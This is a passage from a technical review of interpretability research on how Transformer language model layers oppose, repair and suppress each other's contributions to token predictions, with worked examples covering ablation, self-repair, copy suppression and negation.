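Patrawala and colleagues mention that attention and feed-forward sublayers may communicate through a small set of shared directions. This would make large cosines more common. The standard deviation in their second null model is 0.033, about what random vectors would produce in 940 dimensions rather than 4,096. But shared directions alone would make positive cosines as common as negative ones, so they can't explain why the cosines are consistently negative.

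A few unusual coordinates might matter more. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) cites earlier findings that a handful of dimensions can dominate cosine similarity in Transformer language models. If one layer wrote a very large value into such a coordinate and the next layer removed it, the overall cosine could be clearly negative even if the two contributions were otherwise unrelated. The mismatched pairs rule this out only if the values are the same for every token. Recomputing the cosines without the largest coordinates would show whether they cause the negative values, but Patrawala and colleagues don't report doing this.

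They do examine norm control as an explanation for the opposition. Because RMSNorm removes the stream's length from a sublayer's input, the sublayer can't adjust the size of its contribution to the size of the stream. Training might therefore favour contributions that are too large, which the next layer then corrects. Two model families count against this as the whole explanation. Gemma 2 also normalises each sublayer's output, which should make the length more predictable, yet it shows stronger opposition than the first Gemma. OLMo 2 drops the normalisation of the sublayers' inputs, so the length is no longer hidden, but the opposition persists. The positive eigenvalues are also evidence against norm control as the whole explanation, since a correction for length alone wouldn't reinforce anything. Norm control remains a serious explanation for the negative cosines that Csordás and colleagues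 found, because those cosines compare each contribution with the whole stream.

The first layer's output may also be an intermediate result that the second layer uses and then removes. The step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 could be an example. A layer that took this step by removing the country's direction and writing the capital's would have a negative eigenvalue for the country, even though "Poland" was never a wrong candidate. Patrawala and colleagues' measurements do not distinguish this from the rejection of a wrong candidate.

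All the models in these studies are from 2025 or earlier. Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether the opposition develops in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks, or in models with gated attention.

### Feed-forward blocks and their surroundings

Within a layer, the parts around the feed-forward network can offset its effects in a different way. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) measured how much each token in a text contributes to the vector at each position. They arranged the results in grids called attention maps and compared the maps before and after each step of the computation. They tested several versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, and the smallest versions of GPT-2 and OPT.

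The input to a feed-forward network already mixes information from several tokens, and the network can change the proportions. In the third layer of GPT-2, for instance, it increases the contribution of "rather" to the vector for "than". The residual connection and the next normalisation then undo much of the change, so the proportions end up closer to what they were before the feed-forward network than they were right after it.

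Kobayashi and colleagues trace this to two causes. In most layers, the stream is more than twice as long as the feed-forward contribution, so the map of token contributions for their sum mostly resembles the stream's. The feed-forward outputs also have very large values in a few coordinates, where the next normalisation's learned gains tend to be small. When they ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gains, the average change caused by GPT-2's feed-forward networks fell from 0.15 to 0.02, on a scale where 0 means the ranking of token contributions stays the same.

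They describe these effects as cancelling out, but neither requires vectors that point in opposite directions. The first is dilution, in which a short vector makes little difference to a long one. The second reduces what the next sublayer receives. In GPT-2, the feed-forward contribution stays in the stream at full size, and later layers can still use it. This helps explain how GPT-2 can show strong offsetting here but no opposition between adjacent layers. It is also an example of a few coordinates dominating a measurement, which makes the missing check on the cosines more important.

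### Opposition and the leading token's logit

None of these measurements refers to particular tokens. To see what opposition does to a prediction, take the example above, let c be the entire stream and read it with an output matrix for two tokens:

| Token | Column of E | Logit from c = (4, 3) | Change from the response (−4, 1.5) | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 1) | 4.2 | +0.3 | 4.5 |
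| B | (1, 0) | 4.0 | −4.0 | 0 |

The second layer's response opposes the first layer, with a cosine of −0.54, but increases token A's lead from 0.2 to 4.5. If B's column is instead (1.1, 0), B leads by 4.4 to 4.2 before the response, and the same response lowers B to zero and removes it from first place. The second layer therefore vetoes the leading token only in the second case, even though the vectors and their cosine are the same in both.

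In a wide stream, the cosine between two contributions constrains the logits even less. Suppose it is −0.2, and the leading token's column has a cosine of 0.1 with the first contribution. The column's cosine with the second contribution can then be anything from about −0.99 to +0.95, so the second layer could strongly lower or raise the token's logit, or leave it unchanged.

A close link between this opposition and vetoes is also doubtful because of where the opposition occurs. Adjacent layers oppose each other most in the first two-thirds of the network, where intermediate readings are often a poor guide to the model's final prediction, whereas the composition cases that Geva and colleagues checked by hand come from the last layer. Neighbouring layers could still cancel features that would have led to top-ranked tokens, making a later veto unnecessary, but showing this would require token-level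 measurements.

One could use the Jacobian to isolate the part of a layer's response that reverses the previous contribution, then multiply that part by the output matrix to get token scores. Comparing the leading token's score with those of the other contenders would show whether the reversal mainly affects the leading token. No one appears to have published this measurement.

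## What happens when layers are removed or altered

Token scores and cosines from one completed run can't show whether a layer lowered a token's score because earlier layers had raised it, or would have lowered it anyway. Researchers test this by ablation, replacing one component's output during a run and measuring what changes. If a late layer lowers the leading token's score in response to earlier layers, it should do so less when an earlier layer no longer raises that score.

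### Direct, indirect and total effects

Take a model with two layers and follow the logit of one token. The embedding gives the token 1, and the first layer adds 4. The second layer always adds 0.5 but also subtracts half of whatever the first layer added, so its contribution is −1.5 and the final logit is 3.5. One can remove the first layer's contribution from the final sum, from the second layer's input, or from both:

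| Removed from | Embedding | First layer | Second layer | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | 3.5 | |
| The sum only | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −4 |
| The second layer's input only | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 | +2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2 |

The first layer's direct effect is therefore +4, its indirect effect through the second layer is −2, and its total effect is +2. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Here, removing the first layer lowers the token's score by 2 rather than 4, because the second layer no longer subtracts 2. In a real network, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total as they do in this linear example.

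Direct logit attribution measures a layer's direct effect on the logits. We might expect the total effect of removing the layer to be at least as large, since later layers also lose the information it provided. When the total effect is smaller, something downstream has compensated for the removal.

A later layer can compensate for the loss of an earlier one without opposing it in the normal run. Suppose the second layer normally contributes 0 to the token and contributes 2 when the first layer's output is missing. The first layer's direct effect is still 4 and its total effect is still 2, but now the second layer is a backup. We can tell the cases apart by measuring the second layer's contribution in the normal run. A negative contribution that shrinks toward zero after the ablation indicates erasure, in which a later component removes what an earlier one wrote.

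### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, and stopped just before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated a layer by replacing its output with the one it produced on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 such prompts because single replacements gave noisy results. They tracked the centred logit of the model's most likely token.

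At most layers and on most prompts, the ablation lowered this token's score less than expected from the direct effect. In the examples the researchers examined closely, a later attention layer raised the score more than it had before the ablation, a response they named the Hydra effect. Several late feed-forward layers that lowered the score in the normal run lowered it less after the ablation.

The researchers then ablated each layer on all 1,209 prompts and added up the resulting changes in the direct effects of downstream layers. For attention layers in the middle of the network, this compensation was closely related to the ablated layer's direct effect. At layer 23, where the relationship was strongest, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The compensation was only partial, with a slope below one at every layer past 13, and in the middle layers it restored about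 70% of the lost logit.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. When the ablated layer was early, changes in attention contributed considerably more than changes in the feed-forward layers. By layer 22, the feed-forward response predicted the compensation better, and at layer 23 nearly all of the compensation came from feed-forward layers suppressing the token less.

This is better evidence of an opposing response than Geva and colleagues' count of top tokens, because the prompt stays the same and only the upstream contribution changes. If the feed-forward layers were applying the same correction to every text, their opposition would remain after the ablation, but much of it disappeared.

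The result still does not show a veto. McGrath and colleagues chose the token that the intact model ranks first at the end, so the late layers cannot have removed it from first place. They also measured it against the whole vocabulary rather than its closest rivals. An attention layer's output also does more than favour one token, so the feed-forward layers might respond to something else in it, such as the information that the answer is a sport. Removing only the part of the output that favours the leading token would test this.

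### Heads, neurons and normalisation

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested a smaller change than removing a whole layer, and used more varied text than factual prompts. They ablated single attention heads in models including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B, on text from The Pile, a large training dataset. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the final logit that remains after the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct next token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

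For many heads in later layers, the components that follow compensate on average for part of the effect lost when the head is removed, but rarely for all of it. This self-repair varies greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the later components restore very little, and sometimes they overcompensate, so that removing the head raises the correct token's logit. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect has no clear relationship to the result of ablation. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a single mechanism or simple rule could account for this.

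Part of the compensation requires no change in any later sublayer. The model divides the final stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that helps to predict the correct token usually points partly along the stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream to a smaller scale S′, and all remaining logits grow. If no later sublayer changes its output and the replacement contributes nothing to the token,

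```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × direct effect
```

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 1 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.3 − 1.02 = −0.72 instead of −1, so normalisation alone repairs 0.28 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the attention and feed-forward sublayers run in parallel and only the normalisation follows the heads. For one head, S was larger than S′ on about 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. When they replaced the head's output with zeros instead of a resampled output, S was larger on all of those tokens.

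They estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The estimate covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, and they clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average. They call the figure directional, and elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. Repair through normalisation is not evidence for or against vetoes, because rescaling can't change the ranking of the predicted tokens unless the final normalisation has a bias.

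The other mechanism they identify is "anti-erasure", in which a neuron that had been cancelling part of the head's output cancels less of it after the ablation. They give no overall share for it, because small changes to the set-up could change a summary number. The effect can be large for individual neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron in the last layer that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

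In Pythia-160M, the most compensating neuron usually lowered the correct token's score in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation. Yet the feed-forward layer containing it almost always raised that score overall. Individual neurons can therefore suppress a token while their layer promotes it, and the count based on whole feed-forward outputs would miss that suppression. Which neurons compensated most also varied with the text, and none was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Around 40% of the neurons in the layer changed their contributions, but each change was small and they largely cancelled out, so a few erasing neurons are only part of the mechanism.

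Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer takes the residual stream as a guess at the answer and reduces the remaining error. A later component therefore has less to do if an earlier one has already done the job, and does more if the earlier one is missing. As evidence, they added a GPT-2 medium head's own output, scaled up by as much as five times, to its input. The more they added, the less the head raised the correct token's score. But other heads strengthened their output when given the same test, and the model did not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token.

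### A standing response or a switch

Because ablation compares only two states, with and without a component, it can't distinguish a later component that always subtracts a fixed proportion from one that switches on when something goes missing. To separate them, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varied the strength of an upstream signal in steps. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, judged whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

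Write λ for the strength of the signal from these core neurons. At λ = 1 the run is normal, at 0 the neurons do not distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have the values they would have for the opposite statement. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each downstream component, usually a neuron, supported the right verdict at each strength, and found that a straight line described most of them:

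```
contribution = own + γλ
```

The second layer in the earlier example follows such a line, with own = 0.5 and γ = −2. It contributes −1.5 when the first layer's signal is intact and 0.5 when that signal is absent. A component with a negative γ is called a "counterweight", and one with a positive γ is called a "relay".

Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The proportion is not representative of whole networks, because the researchers selected components whose weights strongly raise or lower words for truth and falsity. They fitted the lines at three strengths and used them to predict the contributions at two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A switch-like response would have stayed flat up to some threshold before rising. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution,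 the next layer's response was also nearly linear.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation here, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures measure different things, and changing the signal in one or two neurons probably alters the residual stream's norm much less than replacing a whole head's output.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe compensation as closer to a switch. They studied a well-known set of heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person mentioned. Removing the three main heads lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight "dormant" backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately does in total.

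The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because a component with a straight-line response can look dormant. With own = 2 and γ = −2, for example, it contributes nothing in the normal run and 2 when the signal is removed. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same GPT-2 circuit responded linearly, all seven with negative slopes. If this holds more widely, the backup in the earlier example and the erasing layer may differ only in their constant term, and a full-strength ablation can't show which description fits better.

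Opposition proportional to a layer's contribution could become a veto when the contest between tokens is close. Suppose one layer raises token A by 4 relative to token B and all other components favour B by 3, so A leads by 1. A counterweight that removes half of the layer's contribution puts B ahead by 1. If the other components favoured B by only 1, a counterweight with the same slope would cut A's lead from 3 to 1 but leave it in front. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the model answered every unmodified prompt correctly, so the counterweights weakened the correct answer without overturning it.

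### Skipped layers and the size of the disturbance

Backup heads in later layers respond to the loss of particular heads, not to any disturbance of a similar size. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for 16 that matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. They removed the main heads and, separately, each matched set, then looked for the heads whose importance grew most. With the main heads removed, this method separated the known backups from other heads with a score of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the matched sets removed, the score averaged 0.40.

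*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an image model that is only partly a Transformer. Its controls keep the size and position of the disturbance caused by removing a block, but break the disturbance's connection to what that block computed. The compensation depends on that connection.

Skipping an entire layer is less informative about opposition, because it removes everything the layer wrote. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the contributions of later layers barely changed. This suggests that later layers compensate little at the level of whole vectors, though a few neurons could still change their effect on one token. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in Transformers that predict from tables of data. In one of them, TabPFN 2.5, performance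 sometimes dropped sharply just after a skipped layer and recovered by the end, but it typically did not recover when the skipped layer was early. The recovery is evidence of repair, but the performance measure doesn't show whether later layers stopped opposing something or supplied a replacement.

### Clearing information after use

A late component may lower a token's logit for a reason unrelated to the prediction, such as to free space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this memory management. In a 50-layer model, the layers before layer 25 contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so space is scarce. They mention two possible signs of deletion. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and some heads attend mainly to the current token and write back a negative version of what they read. They say these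 components might delete information only under certain conditions, which would be closer to a veto than to routine clearing.

The clearest worked case is in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, where Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a language model with only four layers. They measured how much of a head's output b was still present in a later stream a with the projection ratio

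```
PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²
```

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer. It fell close to 0 after attention in the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote against the first head's output. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

To test whether the six heads were responding to the first one, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the information those heads copy but left it in the stream itself. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the deletion depended on the earlier output. The timing also fits clearing information after use, since the second layer could use the output before the third removed it. But the experiment doesn't identify any component that did use it, and the components that removed it are attention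 heads, whereas the veto conjecture concerns feed-forward layers.

This erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading. Across 30 text samples, the more the first head appeared to raise the logit of one of the top two tokens relative to the other, the more the erasing heads appeared to do the reverse (correlation −0.70). On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent effect.

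The researchers then built prompts on which the error would be obvious. GELU-4L completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and attribution assigns a sizeable share of that prediction to the first head. When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution hardly changed. The head was promoting "bottom" regardless of the prompt, and later heads were removing its contribution. Four other heads with high attributions lost most of their apparent effect under the same test, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

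The same attribution would also make the erasing heads appear to suppress "bottom", the leading candidate. That would be a false veto, because these heads remove the first head's output whether or not "bottom" is in the lead. The attributed terms still add up to the correct logit, but it is a mistake to interpret one term as a component's purpose. Adding the terms of the writing head and its erasers before interpreting them would avoid this mistake.

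Clearing space is a less convincing explanation for suppression in the last feed-forward layer, because no later sublayer could use the freed space. That layer's deletions can affect the prediction only through the readout, for instance by removing leftover material that would distort the logits.

### A suppressor that patching did not find

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026) looked for late suppression and found little evidence of it. The researchers asked the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 whether goals were short-term or long-term, using paired prompts such as cooking dinner for the family and becoming a top chef. They then used patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the answer of the run they copied from. Below, "the right answer" means that answer and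 "the wrong answer" means the other one.

When the researchers copied the whole residual stream from successively later layers, the right answer's log-probability rose first, and the wrong answer's fell mostly at later layers. Copying single attention sublayers mainly raised the right answer's log-probability. The researchers therefore suspected that late feed-forward layers push down the wrong answer, as a useful veto would.

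In the patching experiments, no single feed-forward layer suppressed the wrong answer as much as expected. From layer 27 onwards, the largest reduction the researchers cite in the wrong answer's log-probability was 0.12, at layer 27 itself, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the runs. When the direction of copying was reversed, the same layer raised the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.08. They conclude that the reduction builds up from many small contributions by both kinds of sublayer.

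The softmax may account for part of the pattern that prompted the search. Suppose only the two answers have any probability, and a component adds 1 to the right answer's logit. If the wrong answer was ahead by 5, the right answer's log-probability rises by 0.99 and the wrong answer's falls by 0.01. If the right answer was already ahead by 5, its log-probability hardly changes and the wrong answer's falls by almost 1, so the component appears to suppress the wrong answer even though it only promotes the right one. Copying a single sublayer usually leaves the wrong answer ahead, while copying the whole late stream puts the right one ahead, so the apparent division of labour could arise even if no component suppresses the wrong answer. This can't be the full explanation, because copying layer 27 in one direction made both answers more probable, which means other tokens must have lost probability.

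Measuring the difference between the two answers' logits avoids the problem and reveals an exception. When the researchers copied a layer's output at every position in the prompt, only the last feed-forward layer, layer 35, consistently worked against the right answer, by 0.09 in one direction and 0.06 in the other. It lowers the logit for "short" more when "short" is correct than when "long" is. This effect, in a model from 2025, resembles the opposition from late feed-forward layers in Chinchilla. The researchers can't explain it or rule out an artefact of the final normalisation. But on a different task, a choice between less money soon and more money later, the same layer was among the components that most strongly supported the model's choice.

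## Suppression of particular tokens: copying, repeated names and negation

On other tasks, researchers have found components that clearly suppress tokens, and in the best-studied cases they know which token a component suppresses and under what conditions. Most of these components are attention heads, but they are still the best guide to the evidence needed to show that a feed-forward layer vetoes a prediction.

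### Negative heads in a sentence about two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name an average probability of 49% and ranked it above the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

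GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, both numbered from zero, so "head 10.7" is the eighth head in the eleventh layer. In the example, some heads at the second "John" detect that the name is a repeat. At the final word, "to", other heads use that information to make later heads attend less to "John". Three "name mover" heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

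"John" scores lower than the correct name because the name movers mostly don't copy it, so nothing needs to push it down afterwards. The model does push down the correct name.

Wang and colleagues found the two negative heads by patching. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits directly or through feed-forward layers, but not through other heads. Patching a name mover reduced the lead of "Mary", and patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. They also applied the heads' output weights to 1,000 name tokens. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five tokens that the negative heads lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head.

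So the negative heads suppress the leading candidate, "Mary", but don't veto it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) notes that the reduction is too small to change the model's top prediction.

### How copy suppression works

McDougall and colleagues found that the main role of head 10.7 on ordinary web text is to suppress tokens that earlier components predict and that have already occurred in the text. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

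To decide where to attend, a head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at each available position. Let h be the normalised stream at the current position and x_s the normalised stream at position s. The head has learned matrices Q, K and O, where O combines the two steps that turn x_s into an output. Apart from constant scaling factors,

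```
score at position s        = (Q h) · (K x_s)
a_s                        = softmax of the scores over positions
change in the logit of w   = a_s (e_w · O x_s)
```

The last line is the effect of attending to one position, and the head's full effect is the sum over all positions. In the example, h points partly along e_love because earlier layers predict "love", and x_s reflects "love" because that word is at position s. The query and key therefore match, which gives this position a large weight a_s. The matrix O then produces a vector whose dot product with e_love is negative.

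McDougall and colleagues tested the matching step on the whole vocabulary. They computed a query for each token from its column of the output matrix and compared it with the keys for all tokens. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them, but the head doesn't seem to simply match similar vectors, because the match was much weaker when they computed the queries from the vectors that represent tokens as input. The head seems to respond to a token that the model predicts, not just to one it has read.

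The output step also holds for 84.70% of the vocabulary: when the head attends to one of these tokens, that token is among the ten it lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, the figure is 78.24% when the head gives a position more than 10% of its attention. Sometimes the head lowers a related form even more, such as "prison" when the earlier word was "prisons".

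### How much this explains, and what it is worth

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression, the researchers removed everything else. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the stream most strongly predicted, and only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. They then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

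```
share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept)
                      / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)
```

The result was 76.9%, which is high for one mechanism on general text, but the figure depends on the measure. When the researchers used the absolute change in loss, the share was 45%. Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the actual next token. Many other late heads also keep more than half of their effect under at least one of the two restrictions, so a high share is less distinctive than it sounds.

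The 76.9% figure was also calculated with the head's original attention weights taken as given. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention from the predicted tokens' directions alone, they recovered only 25% of the head's effect. They reached 61% by including related words and fitting two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary. The head therefore responds to something in the stream besides the token's own direction.

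The head helps the model only slightly on average. Judging by the scale of the researchers' chart, removing it raises a loss of about 3.03 by no more than 0.014. Half of the benefit comes from the 5% of completions where the head has the greatest effect, and 80% of a sample of these met their criteria for copy suppression. Across all completions, the head does harm almost as often as it helps.

A lower loss doesn't show that the head vetoes anything, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose the next word is "war" and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1:

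| | love | war | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close contest, before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Close contest, after | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Clear lead, before | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Clear lead, after | 60% | 30% | 10% |

"Love" drops from first place only when its lead is small. The loss falls by 0.48 in that case, but it falls by 0.70 when "love" has a clear lead and stays first. Training can therefore reward a head for weakening wrong top predictions even if it seldom displaces them. The criteria for copy suppression don't show how often head 10.7 displaces one, because they only require the suppressed token to be among the ten most probable before the head acts.

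Copy suppression does have another property that a veto needs, which is that it depends on the earlier prediction. In the sentences about two names, the negative heads attend more to a name when the name movers promote it. (This is also why these heads account for 39% of the self-repair after researchers remove the name movers.)

McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in either.

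### Copying develops before suppression

McDougall and colleagues suggest that negative heads form during training to correct early heads, which learn to copy words too readily. They proposed looking at models partway through training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) does this with the sentences about two names, but the suppression it traces acts on the wrong name rather than the right one.

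Dahiya and Blondin mainly used Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which have many available training checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they counted how often the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one. Accuracy starts near 50%, drops well below it, and later rises almost to 100%. They call the drop the below-chance dip and its lowest point the floor. The 160M model reaches its floor, 31.7% accuracy, at step 2,000 of 143,000. The model keeps getting better at predicting text throughout, so the dip doesn't reflect a general failure of training. Nine further runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights all had the same dip.

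At the floor, the model ranks "John" above "Mary" in the example. To find out why, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output at the last word with its average output on sentences without a repeated name. Averaging over many names keeps the inserted output from promoting a competing name, as it might in ordinary patching. They selected heads whose replacement helped the right name on one set of prompts, then tested them on others. The replacement improved the right name's lead in all three models, so the selected heads had been making the error worse.

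A second intervention showed that these heads copy names. The researchers left the target sentence unchanged but replaced the information the heads could copy from the first "John" with information for the other name. The heads' contribution then shifted towards the other name, which wouldn't have happened if they had merely raised the logit of "John" for some general reason.

To study suppression, they found the head in each finished model whose replacement most reduced the right name's lead, then measured the same head at earlier checkpoints. In the finished 160M model, this head gives 93.4% of its attention to the second "John" and strongly lowers that name's logit. At the floor, it gives "John" less than 1% of its attention and has almost no direct effect on the logit. A thousand steps later, its attention to "John" has already risen to 84.9%.

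Finally, they copied the finished head's weights into the model at the floor, leaving everything else unchanged:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name's lead at the floor (logits) | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Gain from replacing the copying heads' outputs | 0.804 | 0.285 | 0.381 |
| Lead after transplanting the suppressing head | 0.849 | 1.876 | 0.984 |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
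| Drop in the finished model's lead when the suppressing head is replaced | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Finished model's accuracy after that replacement | 78% | 90% | 99% |

The transplant closes 35% to 68% of the gap between the floor and the finished model. This is strong evidence that what this one head learns is enough to reverse much of the early mistake, but other changes matter too.

The last row shows the effect closest to a veto in these experiments. Without the suppressing head, the finished 160M model prefers the repeated name on 22% of prompts, far more often than with the head in place, so on many of these prompts the head determines which name ranks higher. But Dahiya and Blondin compared only the two names. At the 160M floor, "John" had an average rank of about 15 in the whole vocabulary, so it typically wasn't the model's top prediction even when it beat "Mary". The measurements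 also don't show whether the head attends to "John" because earlier components predict that name or because the name is repeated.

Two GPT-2 training runs and OLMo-1B show a similar reversal, although the researchers don't claim that the same kinds of heads are responsible. The order fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, since there is little reason to suppress a candidate that nothing has promoted yet. But Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data might produce the same order for another reason, and that testing the idea would require delaying copying during training to see whether suppression is delayed too.

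### Ruling out an answer or promoting another

A model could handle negation by suppression. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it could first promote animals in general and then lower "frog" and other amphibians. Or it could compute a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes answers such as "mammal". *How Language Models Process Negation* finds both mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with promotion the more prominent.

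In Llama-3.1-8B, information about "not" reaches the position of the negated phrase by layer 4. Attention around layer 14 then carries the result to the last position. Accuracy dropped sharply when researchers restricted attention around layer 14 so that the last position could attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no useful information.

They then applied the logit lens to the attention contributions from layers 10 to 18 and listed the ten tokens each layer raised most and the ten it lowered most. A separate language model judged whether any of these tokens was related to the negated phrase or its opposite. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer raised a suitable alternative, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not near the ocean". In just over 30%, the lowered tokens included something related to the concept itself, such as "Europeans" for "not in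 Europe". Both effects were most common at layer 14.

These percentages give the share of examples in which someone can recognise the effect. They don't measure how much it changes the answer. A suitable alternative is also easier to find, because almost any place outside Asia is related to "not in Asia", and nine layers with ten tokens each give 90 chances of a match. Counting matches in the same way for prompts without "not" would show how many to expect anyway.

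The study's search for important feed-forward layers can't separate promotion from suppression either. It scores each contribution y by

```
(e_right − e_wrong) · y
```

where e_right and e_wrong are the output-matrix columns for the two answers. A layer that adds 2 to "mammal" gets the same score as one that subtracts 2 from "frog". The evidence that feed-forward layers promote the right answer comes from inspecting individual features afterwards. The researchers went through about 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable features, on 8 of them. This supports promotion on some prompts, but it is too few to exclude suppression on the rest.

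Adding "not" shifts the balance towards the right answer more than 95% of the time, yet Llama-3.1-8B ranks the right answer above the wrong one on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, and Mistral-7B on 45.2%. The researchers attribute many of the errors to later attention heads that promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog". Restricting attention from a middle or late layer onwards raised accuracy to 67.8% for Llama and 65.9% for Mistral. In about half the cases, then, no later sublayer lowers the wrong answer enough to veto it.

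Parts of a model also work against each other when it is told to avoid a word. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) disabled attention heads one at a time after the instruction "do not mention" a given word, and found that 29.7% of the heads suppressed the word and 26.7% made it more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied both kinds of sublayer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It used 2,500 prompts with an expected one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word.

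On prompts where the forbidden word normally has a probability of at least 80%, its average probability falls from 93% to 22% when the model obeys. In these cases, the logit lens shows the probability rising until about layer 25 and then dropping in the last two layers. Despite this drop, which resembles a late veto, the last feed-forward sublayer still adds 9.7 to the word's logit, compared with 12.4 when the model disobeys. Attention lowers the logit by 1.2 when the model obeys and by 0.8 when it disobeys.

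A word can lose probability while its logit rises, so the model may obey partly because its feed-forward layers promote the forbidden word less than its rivals. Rana measured the layers' contributions against zero, so they can't confirm this. He also sorted the prompts by outcome, which would make the forbidden word's scores higher in the second group under almost any mechanism. The evidence comes from one 2024 model, but it is a clear case where a drop in the leading word's probability doesn't mean that a feed-forward layer contributed negatively to its logit.

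### The search for a feed-forward counterpart

The closest feed-forward case is the listing task in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, where late feed-forward layers lower the logits of answers the model has already given. To see what this suppression depends on, Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to an earlier answer, such as "Beijing" in a list of Chinese cities, and measured how the feed-forward logits changed in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

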